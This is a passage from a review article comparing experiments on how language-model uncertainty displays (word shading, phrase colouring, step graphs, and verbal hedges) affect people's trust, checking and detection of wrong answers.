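Several of the errors were hard to confirm. For example, one answer wrongly described deep vein thrombosis as a common risk of Ocella, a contraceptive pill. The risk is real, so a quick search would find many pages that mention the two together. Participants also reported that some links in the answers were broken or irrelevant. One person reported checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

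Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that prompting people to think critically isn't enough when a task is beyond their knowledge, and that they also need help understanding what they find. Their results support this. The step graph substantially reduced checking, but error detection fell by only 3.4 points in the raw averages and hardly at all in the adjusted ones. Either the graph made up for the missing searches, or the searches had not helped much.

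The results could be different for professionals. A pharmacist would probably recognize that Rhinocort is a steroid spray and need only a small cue to reject the model's answer about it. The translators and programmers in earlier studies could also judge flagged text themselves, whereas most participants in this experiment had to look for someone else's judgment.

### Level, source and display changed together

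The three groups with signals differed in more than level:

| | Answer score | Step graph | Word shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Model's stated uncertainty | Model's stated uncertainty, then adjusted | Generation probabilities |
| Form | Bar with one percentage | Diagram with percentages | Red shading with an adjustable threshold |
| Extra information | None | Which arguments support or attack the claim | None |

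If word shading increased agreement, the cause could be its level, the use of generation probabilities or the red shading. Generation probabilities are a likely cause, since marks based on them also failed to help the programmers whom Vasconcelos and colleagues studied, while marks at the same level from a better source helped more. The drop in checking with the step graph could likewise be due to the diagram, which set out arguments for and against the answer and may have seemed complete.

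Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that using the same methods and displays at every level would have produced unrealistic signals and put some levels at a disadvantage. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare the kinds of tools people might encounter. A bar with a percentage, for example, suits a whole answer but would be impractical if repeated over hundreds of single words.

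But the argument is weaker for the source of the scores than for the display. In their review of earlier research, the researchers note that developers can show generation probabilities for single words, combine them for reasoning steps or average them over an entire answer. They could therefore have used one source at all three levels, at least as a fourth or fifth condition. They chose stated uncertainty for the step graph partly because people in pilot studies found it easier to interpret.

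The comparison between the answer score and the step graph comes closest to isolating the effect of level in this experiment, because both signals started from the model's stated uncertainty. The only significant difference reported between them is that people used links more often with the answer score. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of level from the effects of the diagram and the score adjustment.

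The small number of questions also limits what the experiment can show about level. Everyone in the word-shading group saw shading on the same eight answers, only four of which were wrong. If the key words in one wrong answer happened to be pale, that answer alone could noticeably lower the group's detection rate. The researchers' statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others but assumed that a display had the same effect on every question. They explain that eight answers per person were too few to estimate separate effects reliably.

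Participants set the highlighting threshold with a slider, so two people in the same group could have seen quite different signals. A high threshold left most of the text unmarked, while a low one highlighted many words. This may be one reason why some participants described the shading as an "attention guide" and others called it "visual noise". The paper doesn't report which thresholds people chose or whether the choice affected their accuracy.

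None of the scores was calibrated against real outcomes, and the answers came from a model that was already old when the paper appeared. A newer model would probably get most of these questions right. It might also assign different probabilities to words, so the same word-shading display could have different effects.

The experiment shows that the usual forms of these three signals can affect people differently, and that a more detailed signal doesn't necessarily make them more cautious. Villavicencio and colleagues recommend that designers choose the level according to the behaviour they want, for example word-level signals to increase acceptance or a whole-answer score to reduce overconfidence. This assumes that the level caused the differences, which the experiment's design can't establish.

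Their explanation of the step graph also needs caution because it rests on an exploratory analysis. They suggest that the graph raised people's confidence in the model and lowered their confidence in themselves. In the exploratory analysis, confidence in the model was highest with the graph and lowest with no signal. In the main analysis, it was lowest with the graph, and the groups did not differ significantly.

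### The same questions and similar marks in other experiments

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a reply to it. Two earlier studies overlap with it enough to help interpret its results.

Kim and colleagues gave the same eight questions to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2023. The model answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and were wrong on the same four questions. Accuracy on those four questions was 33.0% among people who saw the answers without any expression of doubt, and 64.7% among people who had no AI answers and could look things up however they liked.

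The first figure is about 20 points below the 52.8% in the later experiment, although neither group saw an uncertainty signal. Participants in the later experiment searched the web much more, perhaps because the search panel was on the same screen or because people had become more wary of AI answers by then. These differences in people and setting mattered more than any difference between displays. The figure for people without AI is higher than the detection rate in all four groups of the later experiment. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a wrong answer can mislead people more than any of these signals helps them.

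Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested word highlighting based on the same kind of score but found it reduced reliance on the model. They recruited 400 people for four groups, one of which saw highlighted advice and another plain advice. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. The highlighting was strong red for words with a generation probability below about 0.37 and pink for those between about 0.37 and 0.61.

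The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. As before, the published rates allow a rough estimate of d′ and c.

| Advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Highlighting significantly increased the share of wrong advice that people rejected (p = .01). The share of right advice that people adopted fell by almost as much, but this change was not significant (p = .1). People's sensitivity to whether advice was right barely changed, while their bias shifted from accepting advice towards rejecting it. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), similarly interprets the study as evidence that such measures can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

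In a second task, participants estimated how many beans were in a jar. Highlighting made them less likely to adopt helpful advice in full (30% with highlighting, 47% without), but had no clear effect on whether they moved towards it at all. They also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right, so the highlighting did not make them aware of their mistakes.

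Highlighting words by generation probability made people more willing to accept answers in one experiment and more willing to reject them in the other. It did not clearly improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in either experiment. Both experiments marked words and used the same type of score, so if both effects are real, something else must explain why they went in opposite directions.

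One possible explanation is that Bo and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so a red word could serve as a reason to keep their own answer. The people answering medical questions had no earlier answer to keep. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the many words without dark shading in a long medical explanation may have reassured them.

The instructions may also have mattered. Bo and colleagues marked only words below fixed thresholds and reminded participants on every page that the colours meant "uncertain" or "slightly uncertain". The shading on the medical answers covered a continuous range, and participants could reduce it with the slider. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same highlighted answers and varying only whether they answer first and whether they can change the threshold.

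## Long answers: colouring phrases and claims

Shading single words by their generation probabilities did little to help people judge medical answers. Marks might work better if they covered whole phrases or numbers, or if the scores behind them were more accurate. Several studies have tested such marks, but some asked people for their opinions of the marks without counting the errors those people found.

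### Six displays of the same scores

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants read a question, an AI answer and a source text that they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong.

Participants first rated the plain answer, then six versions of it that showed how well each part agreed with the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. One style coloured every part, from red for 0 to green for 1. Another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5. The third gave every part a coloured underline and printed its score. Each style had one version that scored single terms, where a wrong name lowered only its own score, and one that scored phrases, where it lowered the score of the whole phrase around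 it.

The second experiment used questions about medicine and human resources. The researchers edited a language model's correct answers to introduce errors. A program then scored each part by how close its meaning was to that of the original wording.

The table gives the average ratings out of 7. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain answer.

| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
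|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31* | 3.67* | 4.74* | 5.03 |
| Weak phrases coloured | 3.22* | 3.38* | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Scores on phrases | 3.21* | 3.55* | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62* | 3.34* | 4.72* | 4.23* |
| Weak terms coloured | 3.49* | 3.18* | 4.88* | 4.44 |
| Scores on terms | 3.54* | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57* |

Do and colleagues conclude that colouring every phrase works best. The clearest evidence for this is participants' preferences. When people in the second experiment ranked all seven versions, colouring every phrase had an average rank of 2.56, significantly better than any other version. Scores on phrases came next at 3.56, followed by colour on weak phrases at 3.62. The evidence that colouring every phrase makes checking easier is weaker, because its advantage over the plain answer was significant only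 in the first experiment.

The two experiments gave opposite results for terms and phrases. Trust was higher with marks on terms than with marks on phrases in the first experiment (3.54 against 3.25) and lower in the second (3.15 against 3.53), and both differences were significant. In the second experiment, two of the term displays also made checking seem harder than plain text did. Do and colleagues suggest that clutter was the cause. The first answer had 10 marked terms, while the later ones had 17 and 39, and a smaller share of those terms were wrong. If clutter was the cause, marks on single terms become less attractive as answers get longer.

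### Whether the extra trust was deserved

Do and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find errors, so none of these ratings measures error detection. Participants also saw the same text seven times, so the first coloured version had already shown them where the errors were. And the researchers knew where the errors were when they produced the scores, which the developer of a working tool wouldn't know.

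The higher trust is also hard to interpret. Participants rated how much they trusted the AI system that had generated the answer. The answer was no more accurate with colours than without, so the colours were no reason to trust that system more. More trust would be reasonable if participants were rating the whole tool, since a tool that marks its errors is safer than one that doesn't. Average trust also stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version, so few participants can have been very trusting.

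Do and colleagues argue that the displays helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. In the first experiment, the 87 people who had doubted the plain answer trusted the system more once they saw the marks, while the 17 who had thought it accurate trusted it less. The second experiment had the same pattern. Good marks should produce this pattern, but it could also arise by chance, because people who start with unusually high or low ratings tend to give more moderate ones later. A better test would include some fully correct answers, to see whether trust rises more for those.

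A much larger experiment found that colours lowered trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, search answers on topics such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Some saw orange on low-confidence passages, with or without green on high-confidence ones. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share the answer, and orange alone reduced them more.

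People who saw the colours trusted the answers less but didn't check them more. They clicked on fewer results and spent less time on the answers than people who saw plain AI answers. Li and Aral had designed the colours to be independent of the information, so the answers didn't necessarily deserve less trust.

The results may conflict because the IBM employees had the source beside the answer and Li and Aral's participants did not. The IBM employees could see that much of the answer was wrong, so accurate marks may have reassured them that the tool had caught the errors. For Li and Aral's participants, an orange passage may have been the first sign of a problem.

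Trust can also rise because people see less of the doubtful content. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared four displays in an experiment with 148 people. One highlighted the weak content, one highlighted the well-supported content, one removed the weak content, and one made it vaguer. Removing the weak content or making it vaguer led to more trust than highlighting did, without lowering the perceived quality of the answers. A designer who aimed only for trust would therefore hide the statements that a reviewer most needs to check.

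### Red and green figures in a shopping task

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) measured people's decisions instead. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every question had a correct answer.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. In the last question, which involved the Toyota 4Runner, the model tended to report the car's cargo space with the back seats up, although the task called for the space with them folded down. Of the people using the search engine, 93% chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so many of the people the model misled probably never noticed.

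The second experiment tested whether colours would help. It had 120 participants and used the older GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities. The tool coloured only the measurements in an answer. A figure was red if its main token had a generation probability of 50% or less, and green if the probability was higher. One group saw no colours, another saw only the red ones, and a third saw both. All three groups did well on two easy questions. On the third question, the model's first answer was often wrong:

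| Display | Correct choices on the third question | Average searches on the third question |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

Both displays significantly improved accuracy by prompting people to check. The colours increased checking mostly where it was needed. Among participants whose first search asked the model for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours made a useful follow-up search on the third question, compared with 2 of 19 without colours. On the second question, which the model usually answered correctly, only 5 of 24 people with colours followed up.

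This gain of about 30 points is larger than any gain from flags in transcription or translation. It is surprising because the colours were based on generation probabilities, which had not helped programmers. One likely reason is that a measurement can be worded in only a few ways, so a low probability is more likely to reflect doubt about the fact than about the wording.

The design also favoured the colours in two ways. First, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the third question, so red appeared mainly where the model was wrong and participants saw few false flags. Second, anyone who searched again received the correct figure, whereas a real model might repeat its mistake. The experiment shows, on a single difficult question, how much accurate flags can help when checking takes only one more search.

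Later experiments suggest such gains are hard to reproduce under less favourable conditions. Similar highlighting did not clearly improve people's judgment of medical answers or of advice on logic questions. Li and Aral's participants clicked less when they saw colours, whereas the car buyers searched more. The car buyers may have found it easier to act on a warning because they had a definite task and knew which figures mattered.

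The conference version of the shopping study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), adds an analysis of participants' comments. People who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The colours made them think about reliability, but they could check a red figure only by asking the same model again.

### Choosing what to check in a long answer

Only a few figures matter when someone compares two cars, but a biography or a scientific explanation may contain dozens of facts, and a reader may doubt something other than a single fact. Before building U-Lens, Mei and colleagues interviewed 12 readers, who doubted words, sentences, whole passages and the relations between statements.

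Their reasons help explain this variety. Exact dates and names made them suspicious, and so did vague wording. Readers who knew little about a topic often doubted a whole passage because they couldn't tell which part might be wrong. The kind of doubt also affected what readers wanted to do next. They preferred to look up a date, but would ask the model to clarify a vague sentence. If they doubted a whole passage, they might ignore it or ask for a new version.

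U-Lens therefore marks all of these kinds of text. A list beside the answer ranks the marks, and selecting one opens a card with an explanation and a suggested check. For words, sentences and passages, the order depends on

priority = 1 − P(supported)

where P(supported) is the estimated probability that the evidence supports the marked text. A small statistical model computes it from signals recorded during generation and from the type of text marked. Mei and colleagues based it on 150 answers, in which an AI judge with web search had labelled 7,059 pieces of text. They used 120 of the answers to develop the model and the other 30 to test it.

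Relations between statements need a different method. A language model looks for statements that seem to conflict. The priority is the model's confidence that they are in tension, which doesn't mean that any of them is false.

In the evaluation, 18 people prepared an AI answer for a teammate and could check only five items in it. With U-Lens, they used an average of 4.87 checks on real errors, compared with 3.25 when every sentence had a label that rated its support as low, medium or high. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels. If they judged right and wrong items equally well, they would have recognized about 3.5 errors with U-Lens and 2.0 with the labels.

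About two-thirds of that estimated gain comes from choosing better items to check. The rest comes from judging those items better, though the improvement in judgment was not statistically significant. U-Lens also improved the notes people wrote for their teammate, but not the reasons they gave for individual judgments. So the system seems to have helped people choose what to check more than it helped them understand what they found.

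The results may make the scores look better than they are, because the researchers used similar automated fact-checking to train the system and to list the errors in the test answers, although one researcher checked that list by hand. Every condition in the study also included a signal, so the study can't show whether either display was better than careful reading alone.

Thirteen of the 18 participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace. But six worried that moving from mark to mark would break up their reading and weaken their grasp of the whole answer. One said that U-Lens could create extra work when there was no time pressure, because they would also search the unmarked text for anything it had missed. Eight said the explanations were too long or repetitive.

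### When colour means support

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) used highlights for the opposite purpose, to mark facts that support an answer. In their method, *HoT* ("highlighted chain of thought"), the model first repeats the question and marks its key facts. It then writes out its reasoning and marks every place where it uses one of those facts, so that a reader can trace each highlighted statement back to the question.

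Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. They had at most two minutes for each answer, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them. The last two columns of the table give rough estimates of sensitivity and bias, calculated from the group averages.

| Display | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ | c |
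|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 | 84.5% | 54.8% | 1.14 | −0.45 |
| Without highlights | 62 | 78.8% | 72.2% | 1.39 | −0.11 |

People worked about 25% faster with highlights but caught 17 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The more negative c indicates that the highlights made them more willing to accept any answer. The evidence is stronger for the loss on wrong answers than for the gain of about 6 points on right ones. If the groups were of equal size and the published standard deviations describe differences between people, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 30 points for the loss and includes zero for the gain.

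Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on real datasets, because models are usually right. Based on the averages in the table, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But people would also accept more wrong answers. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, they would accept about 4.5 of those with highlights and 2.8 without.

A highlight in this system means that a fact came from the question, not that the model used it correctly. Suppose a problem states that 12 boxes hold 8 pens each, and the model adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. The display would correctly highlight "12" and "8", but the answer of 20 would be wrong. A hurried reader might check only that the highlighted numbers match the question. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlighted evidence can create a false sense of reliability.

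Consumer search assistants similarly mark support by attaching links to their statements. In Li and Aral's experiment, broken or invented links increased trust and willingness to share as much as valid ones did. Unlike the colours, links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that source links increased trust more than the other explanations they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the links when a question was subjective.

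A link therefore gives readers a way to check a statement, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so. A statement without a link may be common knowledge, or the assistant may have found no source for it.

### Marking every part or only the weak ones

When a tool colours only weak phrases, an unmarked phrase may have scored well, or the tool may not have scored it. If the tool colours every phrase it scores, readers can tell these cases apart, because green means a good score and plain text means no score.

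Colouring every part can also reveal a middle range. Suppose an answer has 100 phrases, of which 10 are wrong. The counts are invented:

| Score | Phrases | Errors | Share wrong | If only weak phrases have a colour | If every phrase has a colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 6 | 50% | Red | Red |
| Middle | 28 | 3 | 11% | Plain | Yellow |
| High | 60 | 1 | 2% | Plain | Green |

When only weak phrases are coloured, a reader has no hint of where to find the four errors in the 88 plain ones. Colouring every phrase lets a reader who has finished the red phrases go on to the yellow ones and find three of those errors. The fourth is in green text, where the reader is least likely to look.

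This advantage disappears if the tool has only two colours. In the shopping experiment, every measurement that wasn't red was above the threshold, so the green marks added almost no information. The group that saw both colours did 5 points better than the group that saw only red, but each group had about 40 people, so the true difference could be anything from 17 points worse to 27 points better.

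Green seems to reassure people. Li and Aral found that trust fell less when green appeared alongside orange. The other two studies found small differences in the same direction. Participants in the study by Do and colleagues gave higher trust ratings when every phrase was coloured than when only weak ones were, and the car buyers rated the tool's reliability at 4.0 out of 5 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone. None of the three studies measured how often people missed errors in green text. The results for highlighted facts suggest that people could miss them often, as do the X-ray experiments in which people missed more cancers after an all-clear message.

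The length of the answer also matters. The IBM employees preferred colour on every phrase, but the answers they saw had few phrases. U-Lens participants, who worked with longer texts, said that labels on every sentence often marked too much and left them to work out where to start.

A tool could combine the two approaches by scoring every part, showing the weakest first and letting readers reveal the rest. Several people interviewed for U-Lens asked for something like this. One suggested starting with the parts whose confidence was below 30 or 40, and others wanted details only on request. A designer who prefers to colour only the weak parts can at least state beside the answer whether the uncoloured text passed a check or was never checked.

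## Doubt in words: one disclaimer or a hedge on each claim

A language model can also express doubt within the answer, using hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "probably". Unlike colours and underlines, which need a screen and a program to draw them, hedges stay in the text when someone copies it into an email, and a voice assistant can read them aloud.

A hedge can cover a whole answer or a single claim. In both of these invented answers, the only error is the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize, which she won in 1911:

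| Position of the doubt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Opening disclaimer | "I'm not completely sure about this, but Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910." |
| Hedge on the doubtful claim | "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, I think in 1910." |

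The opening disclaimer casts as much doubt on Curie's birthplace as on the wrong year, while the local hedge points to the year. The hedge's position matters, since "she probably won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" would be as vague as a mark on the whole claim. An opening disclaimer is weaker still in speech, because a listener can't go back to it.

Many products also display a fixed notice that the model can make mistakes. The notice is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell them apart. At most, it can make them more careful with every answer. Villavicencio and colleagues write that people often accept wrong answers even though all the major platforms display such warnings, but they did not measure the warnings' effect. A model that writes its own disclaimers can at least limit them to doubtful answers.

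### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

Kim and colleagues tested opening hedges on 404 people, using the eight yes-or-no medical questions that Villavicencio and colleagues later reused. One group saw AI answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half opened with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI answers and looked things up themselves.

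The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no hedges.

| Average result | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
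| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the model's answer, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's unclear". Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The impersonal hedge lowered agreement significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge's smaller drop, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

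An exploratory analysis separated the questions the model answered correctly from those it answered wrongly. The estimates of sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are rough calculations from the published averages.

| Group and answers | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
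| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

People caught more errors when an answer had a hedge, by 8 points with first-person wording and 15 with impersonal wording. The hedge made them less willing to accept any answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect from hedges placed at random.

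People in the first-person group also caught more errors in answers without a hedge than people who never saw hedges (43.6% against 33.0%). There is no sign here that people neglected unmarked answers, although people seemed to neglect unmarked items in some experiments with transcripts and X-rays. Perhaps a few hedges made people wary of the whole system, which would fit their wanting to use it less. But each person saw only about two wrong answers without a hedge, so the difference could also be chance.

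These figures show roughly when a hedge is worth adding. The first-person hedge lowered the share of correct final answers by 3.0 points when the model was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the model was wrong, so it helps overall only if the model's answer has more than a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0/(3.0 + 8.4)). The threshold for the impersonal hedge is 43%. If a model is right nine times out of ten and people react in the same way, a first-person hedge on every answer would lower the share of correct final answers by about 2 points, and an impersonal one would lower it by about 9. Hedging every answer may still make sense where missing an error does far more harm than doubting a right answer.

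Part of the benefit probably came from extra checking. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In a pilot study with only six people, Sohn, Hong and Park also found that hedged answers led people to check citations more.

Not everyone took a hedge as a reason to check. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, but a few thought its makers wanted to avoid liability or had programmed it to add a caveat to any medical advice. Someone who believes either of these explanations has little reason to treat one hedged answer as riskier than another, and a disclaimer on every answer would probably make such beliefs more common.

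### What readers infer from a confident explanation

Random hedges show how people react to the words, but a useful hedge has to match the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared that confidence with the confidence readers inferred from the text. In the main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or PaLM 2, an older Google model. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to the readers.

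The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations left out.

They also describe a calibration gap, which concerns how far confidence is from actual accuracy. To measure it, they sorted the estimates into ranges and computed the expected calibration error:

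ECE = Σ (number of estimates in range / total number) × |average confidence in range − share right in range|

In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The questions were harder than usual because the researchers chose them to cover many levels of confidence, and the models answered only 50–63% correctly. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers.

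In further experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations with the wording "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, these were about 115, 34 and 9 words, and the shortest stated only the answer and the confidence.

Readers' estimates fell with each step down in stated confidence, so they understood the hedges. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them identify wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. A long answer may therefore weaken the effect of its opening disclaimer.

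To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence p, Steyvers and colleagues applied this rule:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

The researchers kept only the responses in which the wording a person had seen happened to follow the rule, and did not run a new experiment with matched wording. In those responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. The improvement might be larger if people saw only matched hedges and learned to trust them, or smaller if they got used to the phrases and stopped noticing them.

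Matched wording still did not improve people's own answers. The questions were multiple choice with four options, and most participants did not know enough to correct the model. When they chose a different option from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time on those questions. Guessing among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants did have some relevant knowledge.

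The question format helps explain why accuracy rose in the experiment by Kim and colleagues but not in this one. Their participants answered yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, and they could also search the web. Reviewing a long text is usually more like answering a multiple-choice question, because doubting a date doesn't supply the correct one.

Instructing a model to sound doubtful can also introduce a new error. To produce the hedges, Steyvers and colleagues told the model to mention that it was unsure and to explain its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly stated that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. In the unsure version, it added that the carts might not move in the same direction, which is impossible while they are stuck together. A developer could avoid this by adding the hedge after the model has written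 its explanation.

### How strongly to hedge

Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the model's help was.

That last detail makes the result hard to use as a guide for error detection. A signal that helps people find errors should work best when it is strong for poor suggestions and weak for good ones. If medium doubt is best in both cases, it probably works through its tone, for example by encouraging players to think for themselves without discouraging them from using the advice. A wrong guess in a game also has minor consequences. The result therefore doesn't justify a moderate hedge on every medical or legal answer. Xu, Song and Lee recommend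 balanced wording but also advise designers to put accuracy first.

*人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("Dual effects of uncertainty expression in human-computer interaction", 2025) describes an experiment in which 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. When the model expressed high uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less but had longer conversations.

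### Training a model to hedge single claims

In all these experiments, each hedge applied to a whole answer. To hedge individual claims, a model has to estimate how doubtful each one is as it writes.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to do this in two stages. In the first, they sampled several answers to each question and had another language model combine them into one, adding statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" to reflect how far the samples agreed. They then trained Llama to imitate the combined answers. In the second stage, a language model simulating a reader used each of Llama's answers to predict the solution to a related question. Llama received a higher reward when the simulated reader's probabilities were more accurate.

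The reward has to discourage both overconfidence and needless hedging. One rule that does so is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to what turned out to be true. The table uses invented numbers for two kinds of claim, one right 60% of the time and the other right 95% of the time:

| Probability the wording leads the reader to assign | Average score if 60% of the claims are right | Average score if 95% of the claims are right |
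|---|---|---|
| 95% | −1.23 | −0.20 |
| 60% | −0.67 | −0.53 |

Scores closer to zero are better. A hedge improves the score for the doubtful claims and worsens it for the reliable ones, so the model can't score well by hedging everything.

The evaluation included people as well as simulated readers. Readers made better-calibrated predictions from the trained model's answers than from those of models trained only to be factual, and accuracy was similar. This is evidence that readers can use local hedges to form sensible expectations. It doesn't show that they would look up the hedged claims or find more errors than in an unhedged text.

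In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split long answers into claims, rewrote the incorrect ones as expressions of uncertainty and trained models on the revised answers. They evaluated the results mainly with automated fact-checking, so their work shows more about where models place hedges than about how readers use them.

None of these studies compared how many errors people caught in a long answer with an opening disclaimer and in the same answer with hedges on individual claims. The case for such hedges rests on the reasonable assumption that it helps to know which claim is doubtful.

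### Whether hedges match the model's confidence

Unless a model is specially trained, its hedges depend on much besides its confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) analysed text from five commercial models and found that the conversation and the subject area strongly influenced how the models expressed doubt. A model might therefore hedge a claim in one conversation and state it flatly in another.

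In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answers were right when it used each of several phrases, such as "fairly confident". The accuracy associated with each phrase was fairly stable across similar questions but inconsistent across different kinds of question. If, for example, "fairly confident" answers were right 85% of the time in history and 60% of the time in medicine, a reader who had learned what the phrase means in one subject would misjudge it in the other.

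Better prompts and training can reduce the mismatch. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of how confident various hedges sound and used them to score the wording of model answers. Most models expressed their confidence poorly by default. Carefully designed prompts made the hedges about as informative as other confidence measures, and additional training improved them further.

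Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for overconfident wording. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which can make an answer more convincing than it should be. A model also writes its answer first and then continues with text that fits it, so the explanation may only justify the answer already given. They did not test either reason. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hedge differently.

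Even a model that expressed its confidence perfectly would hedge many correct answers, because its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence score. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

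If the model hedged those answers instead of withholding them, it would hedge about 60% of all answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would hedge at least 375 correct ones and about 230 wrong ones. The hedges would cover 92% of the errors, but no more than 38% of the hedged answers would be wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

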